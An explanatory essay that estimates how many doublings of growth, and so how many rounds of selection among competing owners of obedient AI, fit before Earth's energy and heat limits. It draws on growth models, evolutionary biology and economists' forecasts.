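# How many rounds of selection fit between transformative AI and resource limits or permanent lock-in

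## What a round of selection is and how it changes shares

Selection is the process by which variants that grow faster or last longer come to make up more of a population. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, and economists later applied it to firms. Since the 1990s, a small literature on the long-term future has applied it to whoever will control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The subject is whose aims will direct most of the world's resources after transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most productive work. The assumption is that AI systems work as intended and serve owners who compete with each other, whereas much writing on AI risk is about systems that escape human control.

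An owner here (the literature also says "principal") is a person, company, state or bloc whose AI systems faithfully pursue its aims. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that human labour will not be able to compete with AI labour in the long run, but that human values might still compete, because one party can do the labour while another's values direct it. For example, an AI assistant could earn money and fight for its owner, then hand over the proceeds for the owner to spend on whatever the owner cares about.

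On that picture, aims would make no difference to who wins if every owner adopted its rivals' faster-growing methods and kept its own aims. A utilitarian and someone who wants only paperclips would trade, build and fight in the same way, and would differ only in how they spent what they had gathered. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a name taken from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A plainer term is strategy copying. Carlsmith also lists ways in which copying could fail. A rival that cares only about expansion might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which an owner that wanted the galaxy for something else would not do. Some owners have scruples about lying or exploitation. Some want to keep biological humans alive, and humans are fragile and have to be defended. An owner that worries less about whether its successors share its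 values spends less effort making sure they do. Wherever copying fails, some owners grow faster than others for as long as the contest lasts.

How long selection takes matters a good deal. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on which values would spread through a space-faring civilization, argues that expansion-prone values gain ground within a civilization unless lock-in comes first. Lock-in is a state in which shares of power, or the values behind them, are very unlikely ever to change. One commenter expects the effect to be fairly weak, since selection seems to need many diverse agents competing over a lengthy period, and the current contest over advanced AI creates little pressure of that kind. The essay's author replies that the relevant contest is a race to expand into space, which has not started. Neither estimates how long the period of competition would need to be.

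Estimating the number of rounds requires a model. The simplest has a handful of owners whose obedient AI systems can build factories, power plants and computers, and so more AI. Each owner's starting share is the fraction of total productive resources it holds when the count begins. The total then grows until it reaches a resource limit, when the owners are using all of some accessible supply, such as sunlight on Earth. The final shares depend on the owners' starting shares, their growth rates and luck.

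### Two clocks

A round of selection is one opportunity for a strategy that grows or survives better to gain share. Both growth and the removal of owners provide such opportunities, but on different timescales.

Growth comes in doublings. A doubling is a twofold increase in a stated quantity, such as energy use, output or the number of robots. Half of what exists at the end of a doubling did not exist at its start, so the shares depend on who built the new half. If the quantity starts at one level and cannot pass a ceiling, the number of doublings in between is

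N = log₂(ceiling / start).

A ceiling 1,000 times the starting level leaves room for about 10 doublings, and a ceiling a million times the starting level leaves room for about 20. Because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the ceiling, overestimating the ceiling by a factor of two adds only one round to the count. For the same reason, even very large growth allows few rounds. Energy use could double roughly 13 times from today's level before it matched all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and roughly 44 times before it matched the Sun's whole output.

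The formula does not depend on how quickly the doublings happen. An economy that doubles every 20 years takes 200 years to double 10 times. Under explosive growth, in which output doubles in about a year or less, 10 doublings take at most a decade. Under superexponential growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so the last few doublings take even less time.

A replacement event occurs when one owner loses its position and another takes over. Owners die, fall to coups, go bankrupt and lose wars, and the number of these events depends mostly on how much time passes. Suppose that an owner's position changes hands once every 50 years on average. In the economy that doubles every 20 years, we would expect four replacements before it reaches a ceiling 10 doublings away. In the economy that doubles every year, we would expect 0.2. Faster growth therefore reduces the number of replacements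 before the ceiling but not the number of doublings. A boom may also make bankruptcies and wars more frequent, which would offset some of this reduction.

AI models are also replaced, on a much shorter cycle. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats one round of training and deployment as an AI generation. Each lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 of them fit into a human generation of 25 to 30 years. Generation time is the time it takes to go once round a feedback loop, whether the loop produces the next model or the next set of factories. A single decade may therefore include dozens of rounds of selection among models but hardly one among their owners.

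Doublings end when the owners reach the resource limit, but replacements can continue long afterwards, until something locks the shares in place.

Microbiologists face a similar choice of clock. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares two common ways of scoring a mutant against the original strain. Per-cycle fitness is the difference between the two strains' logarithmic growth over a fixed period, from one feeding to the next. Per-generation fitness measures time by the population's own growth, and is the ratio of the same two numbers. Fink and Manhart show that the two scores can rank mutants in opposite orders. The same could happen with owners. An owner that completes 12 doublings while its rivals complete 10 gains a lead of 2 doublings by growing 20% faster. One that completes 6.5 while its rivals complete 5 gains a lead of only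 1.5, even though it grew 30% faster. The percentage describes how good the strategy was, but the final shares depend on the lead, which is that percentage multiplied by the number of doublings the rivals complete.

### How much faster an owner has to grow

Take an owner that rises from 10% of the total to 90% while the total doubles N times. The total has grown by a factor of 2^N and the owner's share by a factor of 9, so the owner's resources have grown by 9 × 2^N. Its rivals' combined share has dropped from 90% to 10%, which means that their resources have grown by 2^N / 9. Since log₂ 9 is about 3.17, the owner has gone through N + 3.17 doublings and the rivals through N − 3.17. Both did so in the same stretch of time, so the owner must have grown, on average,

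(N + 3.17) / (N − 3.17)

times as fast. Subtracting one gives the growth advantage: how much faster one owner grows than another, as a fraction of the slower owner's growth rate. It is the same quantity that Fink and Manhart call relative fitness per generation.

The table lists the result for several values of N. The last column gives the result for an owner whose share goes from 1% to 99%, using 6.63 instead of 3.17.

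| Doublings of the total (N) | Owner's doublings, 10% to 90% | Rivals' doublings | Times as fast, 10% to 90% | Times as fast, 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.17 | 1.83 | 4.46 | possible only if rivals shrink |
| 10 | 13.17 | 6.83 | 1.93 | 4.93 |
| 13 | 16.17 | 9.83 | 1.64 | 3.08 |
| 30 | 33.17 | 26.83 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| 44 | 47.17 | 40.83 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 83.17 | 76.83 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

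To go from a 10% share to 90%, an owner needs the same lead in every row, 6.34 doublings, or a factor of 81. More rounds only reduce how much of that lead the owner must gain in each one. With 5 doublings available, the owner must grow about four and a half times as fast as everyone else, which is hard to imagine unless the others have nearly stopped investing. With 44, growing 16% faster is enough.

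By the same formula, small growth advantages change shares slowly. An owner that starts at 10% and grows 5% faster than its rivals holds about 12% after 5 doublings, 15% after 13 and 33% after 44. To reach 90%, it would need 130 doublings at that advantage, 637 at a 1% advantage and still 35 at a 20% advantage.

Starting shares matter most when rounds are few. For any starting share p and final share q, the owner has to grow

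[N + log₂(q/p)] / [N + log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

times as fast as its rivals. An owner that begins with half of everything can reach 90% in 13 doublings if it grows 30% faster than the rest. Starting from 10%, it would have to grow 64% faster. Over 44 doublings the two requirements are about 8% and 16%, so the absolute difference between a strong start and a weak one shrinks from 34 percentage points to 8.

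A steady growth advantage changes an owner's share unevenly. Each round adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, which are the owner's share divided by everybody else's. Fink and Manhart therefore recommend using this scale, the logit, rather than the share itself or its logarithm. Going from 10% to 50% takes as many rounds as going from 50% to 90%, because the odds rise ninefold in both cases. Going from 1% to 10% takes slightly more rounds, because the odds must rise elevenfold, even though the share rises by only nine points. An owner with a better strategy but a tiny initial share can therefore look unimportant for most of the contest.

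The formula allows growth rates to vary from year to year, since only the ratio of the averages matters. It simplifies by treating the rivals as a single block. If some rivals grow faster than others, they come to dominate the block and its growth speeds up, so the owner outside it has to grow faster to keep the same advantage. The formula also assumes that shares change only through growth, not through conquest, merger or gift, and that the growth advantage doesn't depend on size, although a larger owner may well grow faster because it is larger.

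### When luck outweighs strategy

Shares also change through drift, meaning luck rather than differences in strategy. A harvest might fail, a reactor design might turn out badly, or a war might be lost. Over a few rounds, such events can change shares more than a real difference in growth does.

A comparison of two owners shows when this happens. Take the logarithm of the ratio of their resources, counted in doublings. In each round it shifts by d on average, because one owner has the better strategy, and luck scatters the shift around that average with a standard deviation of v. After k rounds the trend has added up to k × d. If luck in one round is independent of luck in the next, good and bad rounds partly cancel, and the typical scatter comes to only v × √k. The trend catches up with the scatter when k × d = v × √k, which is to say after

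k = (v/d)²

rounds. Lo and Zhao prove the underlying result for lineages of AI systems. The log ratio of two lineages drifts, generation by generation, at the difference between their average growth rates, and after k generations its fluctuations around that trend are of order √k.

Suppose that one of two equal owners gains an average of 0.05 of a doubling on the other each round, a growth advantage of about 5%. Suppose also that luck typically moves the ratio between them by 0.3 of a doubling, or about 23%, in either direction. The threshold is then (0.3/0.05)², or 36 rounds. After 13 rounds the expected lead is 0.65 of a doubling and the typical scatter is 1.08. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the owner with the worse strategy is still ahead about 27% of the time. After 44 rounds, that owner is ahead about 13% of the time. The threshold is a weak standard, since the worse strategy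 still leads about 16% of the time at 36 rounds. Reducing that to about 2% takes 144 rounds, four times as many. Halving the advantage also quadruples the number of rounds needed.

An owner that starts behind needs time to catch up even without bad luck. Lo and Zhao show that a better type's expected time to catch up is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its advantage per generation. If an owner has 10%, its single rival has 90%, and the owner gains the same 0.05 of a doubling per round, this lower bound is 3.17/0.05, or 63 rounds. Lo and Zhao also simulate AI lineages that differ in how much of their effort goes into serving humans. The median time for the population to come close to the mix that selection favours was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations.

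Biologists can often ignore drift because they deal with large populations, in which the luck of individuals averages out. They usually test for this by multiplying a variant's advantage by the effective population size, and selection dominates when the product is clearly above 1 (*Experimental Evolution as a High-Throughput Screen for Genetic Adaptations*). Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026), in *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*, calculate the effective size by dividing the head count by the variance in the number of descendants, so a population in which a few lucky individuals leave most of the offspring counts as small. A 5% advantage gives a product of 250,000 in an effective population of five million, but only 0.25 among five owners. The test is meant for organisms that reproduce one at a time and applies only roughly to owners, but the two products differ by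 a factor of a million.

Having a million robots doesn't protect an owner if one lost war takes all of them. Lo and Zhao's model centres on this kind of shared misfortune. Copies of an AI system run on the same weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit every copy at once, and adding copies doesn't reduce that risk. In the long run, selection then favours the strategy with the highest average logarithm of growth, which may be one that grows more slowly than others in most rounds.

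Suppose a careful owner doubles its resources every round, while a reckless one has a 90% chance each round of tripling its resources and a 10% chance of losing 99% of them. The reckless owner has the higher average growth factor, 2.7 against 2, but it averages only 0.76 doublings a round against the careful owner's 1, so the careful owner wins given enough rounds. That could take a long time, because the reckless owner's results scatter by about 2.5 doublings a round (v) and the gap in average growth is only about 0.24 doublings (d), which makes (v/d)² roughly 108 rounds. The reckless owner has about a one in four chance of avoiding disaster for 13 rounds, and if it does, its resources will have grown almost 200 times as much as the careful owner's. The reckless owner can therefore win a short contest even though it would lose a long enough one. With so few rounds and such large shocks,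 the bell curve is also a poor guide, and it is better to count the possible disasters one by one.

### Thirteen doublings in a flask

These rounds are few compared with those in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* founded from one ancestral strain. Every day, according to Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, someone moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply 100-fold and then run out of glucose. That is 6.64 generations a day (log₂ 100), so 13 doublings take about two days and 44 take just under seven. Lenski's *Introduction to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE)* says the laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations, or 75 days, so a contest of 44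 doublings could begin and end between two samples. By November 2025 the experiment had reached 82,500 generations, according to its website (The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, 2025).

Fitness in the experiment is a growth ratio like those in the table above. The researchers mix evolved bacteria with their ancestor, let them compete for the same glucose, and divide one growth rate by the other. *The stagnation paradox* cautions that a fitter strain wins in direct competition but need not do better in a flask of its own. The evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when grown separately. Likewise, an owner's method can win share from rivals without enlarging the total, and Carlsmith's galaxy-burning expansionist would shrink the total.

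The gains took a long time. A typical population became about 70% fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, as Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports. Improvement came in steps during the first 2,000 generations or so and then slowed. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 further competitions with nine of the populations, and found a gain of about 5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. They were testing a curve that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations,

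w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950,

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The curve underestimated the late gain somewhat, at 3.9%, but it did far better than a rival curve with a built-in upper limit.

By this curve, the bacteria took about 700 generations to gain the 16% advantage that an owner would need to go from a 10% share to a 90% share in 44 doublings. They took about 36,000 generations, or some 15 years of daily transfers, to gain the 64% advantage needed to do it in 13 doublings. The curve puts their advantage at 2% at generation 44, which is probably too high because the curve smooths over the early steps.

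The comparison is only a loose forecast for owners of AI, mainly because the differences that selection acts on have a different source. Lenski started each population from a single cell, so selection had nothing to act on until new mutations appeared. Useful ones then had to spread from one cell to millions. In *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009) traced a mutation that raised fitness by about 5% when they put it into the ancestor. It spread through its own population between generations 500 and 1,500. The share formula accounts for much of that time. About five million cells survive each daily transfer, so a mutant that starts as one of them needs a lead of 22 doublings to make up half the population, which takes some 450 generations at a 5% advantage. An owner that starts with a 10% share needs a lead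 of 3.17 doublings to reach half.

Owners would also differ from the first day in how much they reinvest, what risks they accept and what they refuse to do. Lenski recalls that the designers of older selection experiments on fruit flies deliberately began with varied populations because they could not otherwise have seen a response in the time they had. Selection among owners can likewise start without waiting for new strategies to arise, though it may still have to wait for some. One of the 12 bacterial populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium all along, after about 31,000 generations, and none of the others had done so by generation 75,000. A growth strategy that nobody has thought of when the count begins could also take a long time to appear, although owners and their AI systems can search for one deliberately.

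Other differences slow selection among owners. Each flask holds some 500 million cells at the end of the day, while there are only a handful of owners, so the bacteria face far less drift. After 50,000 generations, the populations had gained about 70% in fitness, and a typical pair differed by only a few percent. Lenski also chose a strain that can't pass genes between cells, so a lineage that lacks a useful mutation has to wait for its own or die out. An owner that sees a rival pulling ahead can instead copy the rival's methods, and if the copy is good enough, the growth advantage disappears before the doublings run out.

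## Automated industry on Earth

Factories, mines and power plants that ran without human workers could keep building more of themselves until they reached a planetary limit. Each doubling would be a round of selection in which some owners could gain on others. Energy is the easiest quantity to count, because every machine needs it and physics limits total energy use on Earth.

### Sunlight and waste heat

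*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 8,600 times as much, so energy use could double 13.1 times before matching it. The paper gives this as 9.1 e-foldings, or increases by a factor of e (about 2.72), which convert to doublings when divided by ln 2 (0.693).

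Using all that sunlight would require covering the whole planet, including the oceans, with perfect solar panels. Panels that covered only the land and turned 20% of the light into electricity would produce about one-seventeenth as much, which removes four doublings and leaves nine.

Fusion could supply far more energy than sunlight does. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for 25 billion years at today's rate of use. But heat limits how much energy industry could use on Earth. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster as it warms. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use would bring the surface to 100 °C after growing by 10.0 e-foldings, or 14.4 doublings. Their figure implies a starting temperature of about 255 K (−18 °C), which is Earth's apparent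 temperature from space. Starting from the average surface temperature, 288 K (15 °C), gives 13.4 doublings.

People could not live on a planet anywhere near that hot, as DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out, so a habitable limit comes earlier. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from waste heat with a simple balance between incoming and outgoing energy. Their equation amounts to

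ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + P/S)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is 288 K, P is the heat that industry releases and S is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The table applies it to several thresholds, most of them from the same paper.

| Warming from waste heat | Expected effect | Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | possible global collapse of biodiversity | 520 | 9.0 |
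| 12 °C | large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,070 | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | "moist greenhouse", in which the planet may lose much of its water | 4,400 | 12.1 |
| 85 °C | surface at 100 °C | 11,000 | 13.4 |

These counts are probably a little high, because the equation leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the warming.

Solar power heats the planet less than fusion. Balbi and Lingam show that panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would otherwise have reflected. With perfect panels, this extra heat is about 30% of the energy produced, so warming reaches the 6 °C threshold after 10.8 doublings instead of 9 with fusion. Covering the entire planet with panels would warm it by about 27 °C, while getting the same power from fusion would warm it by more than 70 °C.

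If owners want to keep the biosphere, they have about 9 to 11 doublings on Earth. To go from a 10% share to 90% in 9 doublings, an owner would have to grow 2.1 times as fast as its rivals, compared with 1.64 times as fast if there were 13 doublings. Growing 5% faster than its rivals over 9 doublings would raise its share from 10% to only about 13%. Starting shares would therefore largely determine final shares unless some owners grew much faster than others.

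Restraint could cause some of these differences, because everyone's machines heat the same planet. Suppose an owner with half of all industry stopped growing at the ninth doubling to protect the climate, while its rivals' industry doubled three more times. The restrained owner's share would fall from 50% to 11%. Moving industry into space would remove the heat limit and this penalty for restraint.

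Output can also grow faster than energy use if machines get more work out of each joule. Output doublings equal energy doublings plus log₂ of the gain in efficiency, so a hundredfold gain adds 6.6. The room for improvement depends on the machine. In a discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, one commenter objects to the example of electric motors and pumps, which already run at around 90% efficiency and so have less than a fifth of a doubling left. The commenter's counterexample is a heat pump working across a temperature difference of 10 °C, which could in theory deliver about 30 times as much heat as the electricity it consumes. Today's heat pumps typically deliver three or four times as much, so they have about three doublings left. If owners copied each other's designs, they would all get these gains and their shares would stay the same.

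### Counting robots gives thirty

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, leads to a much higher count. The note starts from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far. It assumes that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts, and that each needs 100 watts, as a human body does. Earth could then support 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times as many as today, which is 30 doublings.

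Robots have more doublings ahead of them than energy use does, mainly because there are so few robots now. At 100 watts each, 100,000 robots draw 10 megawatts, about one two-millionth of the world's energy use. Their number can double 21 times before they use as much energy as the world economy does today. Getting from that level to 10¹⁶ watts takes nine more doublings for both robots and energy use, so the two counts differ only by the first 21.

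Selection would have a larger effect over 30 rounds, with a 5% growth advantage raising an owner's share from 10% to 24%. But for most of the first 21 doublings, robots would be a very small part of what anyone owned. A company or state with steelworks, power stations and money but no robots could buy or build robots later and lose little by waiting. The early rounds would matter more if the first robot makers refused to sell and nobody could copy their robots.

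For shares of total resources, it makes more sense to start counting once robots are a large part of the economy. If the count starts when robots match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, 15 doublings remain, close to the 13 for energy. The ceiling is also a rough estimate. If each robot drew a kilowatt, there would be room for about three fewer doublings, and the factories that made the robots would need energy too.

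### How fast industry could copy itself

The most detailed estimate of how long a doubling would take comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that technology otherwise stays as it is. The only limit on growth is then how quickly factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves.

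The data come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. From these and other official statistics, Binder builds three tables. One, A, lists how much of each good an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. Another, B, lists how much equipment and building stock the industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The last, D, lists how much it must spend each year to replace what wears out. If x is the list of every industry's output and c is what people consume, then

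x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c.

In words, industries use up some of their output, replace worn-out capital with some, install some as new capital and sell the rest to consumers. Binder sets c to zero, so that industries reinvest everything, and looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate g. The equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix. Only one mix with positive output in every industry solves it, and its g is the fastest growth that the economy can sustain. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s.

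To illustrate the equation, suppose an economy has a single industry in which each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of repairs, and requires 75 cents' worth of capital. That leaves 45 cents for new capital, so the capital stock grows at 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in ln 2/0.6, or 1.16 years.

The real tables give similar numbers. With free labour and factories running their present hours, g is 0.61 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Binder then adds costs one at a time, under different assumptions about factories' running hours. In the "emergency" column, they run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, and in the next column they run without stopping.

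| Costs included so far | Present hours | Emergency | No downtime | Doubling time in years, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| + robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 |
| + costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| + construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| + consumption, on a standard savings model | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 |

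The cost of robots and computers reduces growth surprisingly little. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, it would earn that back in about six weeks. A server and its share of a data centre cost $425,000 and, using Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, replace over a hundred workers. That estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times as much computing, the emergency rate would still be 0.46, a doubling every year and a half. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder concedes that growth could slow sharply if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, but expects the drag to end as costs fall. Readers also suggested chip factories as a bottleneck, but Binder thinks they are too small a part of the total to hold the rest back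 for long.

The allowance for mining matters more. Doubling the amount of capital that mines and wells need lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 a year, and multiplying it by 10 lowers the rate to 0.32. Oil and gas account for most of the reduction. Building an economy four times as large, which takes only two doublings, would use up most of the world's oil reserves. An economy that ran on solar panels and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year, or 0.50 with nuclear power, before accounting for construction lags. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder puts doubling times for an economy without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

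Construction lags slow growth because capital in a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. The table's figures include an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of building. With two-year waits for buildings, the lags alone would cut the emergency rate from 0.79 to below 0.5.

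The result is similar outside the United States. Binder's coarser free-labour estimates for 15 other rich countries fall between about 0.4 and 0.7 a year, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable.

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy does not. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output to about 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Binder models the changeover in the second part of the series, keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. Energy is the slowest important sector to expand. With realistic lags, energy output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, after which growth approaches its maximum. The changeover adds three to four years to the total.

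In the third part, Binder considers how industries could grow faster by changing their methods without inventing anything new. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Cheap, short-lived machines make more sense when the economy doubles every year. Industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, so some older methods would also make more sense once labour is cheap. The maximum growth rate with 1947 methods was more than twice the rate with today's methods. Binder's central estimate with all these changes is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

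### Growth that speeds up

Forethought reaches a similar starting speed with two rougher estimates. The first notes that American manufacturers own about twice as much physical capital as the value they add each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under expert AI management might reduce this to a year or less. The second compares what a robot costs with what it earns. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheaper design and management lowers it to about one year. Forethought describes its note as rough, and the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" where the main text gives about one.

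What Forethought adds to Binder's picture is learning. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, and if robots cost half as much to make, a given stock of robots can double in half the time. The note collects estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve:

- chemicals, 1 to 10
- computer hardware, 1 to 2.5
- energy technologies, 2 to 10
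- the economy as a whole, 3
- computer chips under Moore's law, 0.2

For robots, the authors expect between 1 and 5.

Taking the figure for the whole economy, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total in years is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + …,

which never exceeds 6, however many doublings there are. Thirteen take 5.7 years and 30 take just under 6. If costs halved only once every five doublings, the total would stay below 10 years.

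Doubling times cannot shrink forever, and Forethought uses biology to estimate a minimum. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so doubling times of days or weeks seem possible for machines complex enough to rebuild an economy. A six-week minimum would hardly change the total time for 13 doublings, since only the last would otherwise take less than six weeks, but it would extend the total for 30 doublings to 7.7 years.

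Construction lags are a more serious brake. Binder illustrates why with an economy in which capital produces more capital at rate a, but each new piece takes a time L to come into use. Its growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

When the lag L is short compared with the doubling time, the growth rate g is close to a, its value without a lag, but when L is long, g rises only with the logarithm of a. With a three-month lag, making capital 20 times as productive shortens the doubling time from 1.2 years to about eight weeks, whereas without the lag it would fall from a year to 18 days. If the lag stayed at three months throughout, 13 doublings would take about 7.5 years instead of 5.7.

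The learning curves also apply less well to the rest of the economy than to robots. A product gets cheaper with each doubling of production. Few robots have been built so far, so they have many doublings ahead, while steelworks and power stations have already been through most of theirs. Forethought acknowledges that if some essential kind of capital improves more slowly than robots, it could hold everything else back.

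The next table compares several assumptions about speed. Its last column uses the earlier example of a position that changes hands once every 50 years on average.

| Assumption | Years per doubling | Years for 13 doublings | Expected changes of owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% annual growth | 23 | about 300 | 6 |
| 15% a year, like AI's recent electricity use | 4.6 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | 2 | 26 | 0.5 |
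| Binder's estimate with lags | 1.2 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Growth rate doubles every three doublings | 1, falling to 3 weeks | 6 | 0.1 |

At 3% growth, successors with possibly different aims would have replaced most of the original owners by the end, while at Binder's rates most of the original owners would still be in place.

### Whether growth would be explosive

Most economists expect far slower growth than Binder's rates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published scenarios that range from an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year to growth of 30% a year. Thirteen doublings would take over 400 years at the low end and 34 years at the high end.

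*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes the fast end of its range from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought such growth could begin by the end of this decade.

Doubt about AI itself explains only part of this. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median expert expected annual US growth of 2.5%. The survey also described a scenario of rapid progress, in which robots could do every task in autonomous factories. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to 2030, and their median growth forecast under it was 3.5%. AI experts expected 5.3% by 2050 in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* (2026). Even at 5.3% a year, 13 doublings take about 175 years.

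Some of the gap arises because the survey question was about GDP, which weights goods by their prices, whereas Binder counts physical output and does not convert it to GDP. If machines made steel a thousand times more plentiful and nearly free, the extra steel might add little to GDP. Physical output is the better measure in a contest over who controls industry and energy.

The economists' main argument concerns weak links, meaning tasks that everything else depends on and that machines cannot yet do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as a combination of many tasks that substitute poorly for each other, so total output stays finite even if most tasks are done without limit. Suppose that people initially do all of a large number of equally important tasks, and machines then take over 95% of them and do them without limit. With the paper's preferred elasticity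 of substitution, 0.3, total output rises only 3.6-fold if the displaced workers do not move into the remaining tasks.

If everyone moves to the remaining 5% of tasks, however, the same formula gives a 72-fold rise, or about six doublings. Binder makes a similar reply but assumes, more strictly, that tasks cannot substitute for each other at all. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks. For all 13 doublings to happen, the share of tasks that only people can do would have to shrink to about 0.2% on Jones and Tonetti's formula, and to about 0.01% on Binder's assumption. The need for human work could therefore end growth after four to six doublings, but only if that share never fell below 5%.

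Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on how fast it shrinks. When they set their model to match American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Their model therefore also produces explosive growth once machines can do everything, and they differ from Binder mainly over how long that takes. Binder's analysis starts when automation is complete. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

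Critics of the weak-links forecasts think that the last tasks will be automated sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a mechanism in which data let machines take over more tasks and the added output pays for more machines. Even if capital and labour complement each other at any given moment, the set of tasks that need labour keeps shrinking, and output can still become infinite in finite time.

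That reply works well against permanent weak links, but less well against slow ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate their rates from decades of evidence, while nobody has yet observed AI that can do all physical work. But those rates come from a period when people had to do the research and engineering behind each new machine, so they may be a poor guide to a time when AI does most of it.

Another objection is that nobody would buy the output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary companies would reinvest everything for long. It applies less to owners who want the industrial capacity itself, such as a state preparing for war or anyone who expects control of resources to matter later.

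Raw materials weaken the case for all 13 doublings more than either side of the debate suggests. Binder examines minerals only up to an economy ten times today's size, which is 3.3 doublings. At that size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, close to the grade below which extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Iron is far more plentiful, but after 13 doublings of today's mining rate, the 800 billion tonnes of known ore would last about two weeks. Ordinary rock contains plenty of iron and aluminium, and owners with thousands of times today's energy could process it. Even so, materials would probably double fewer times than energy, and much of the later growth would have to go into things that use a lot of power per tonne, such as computing.

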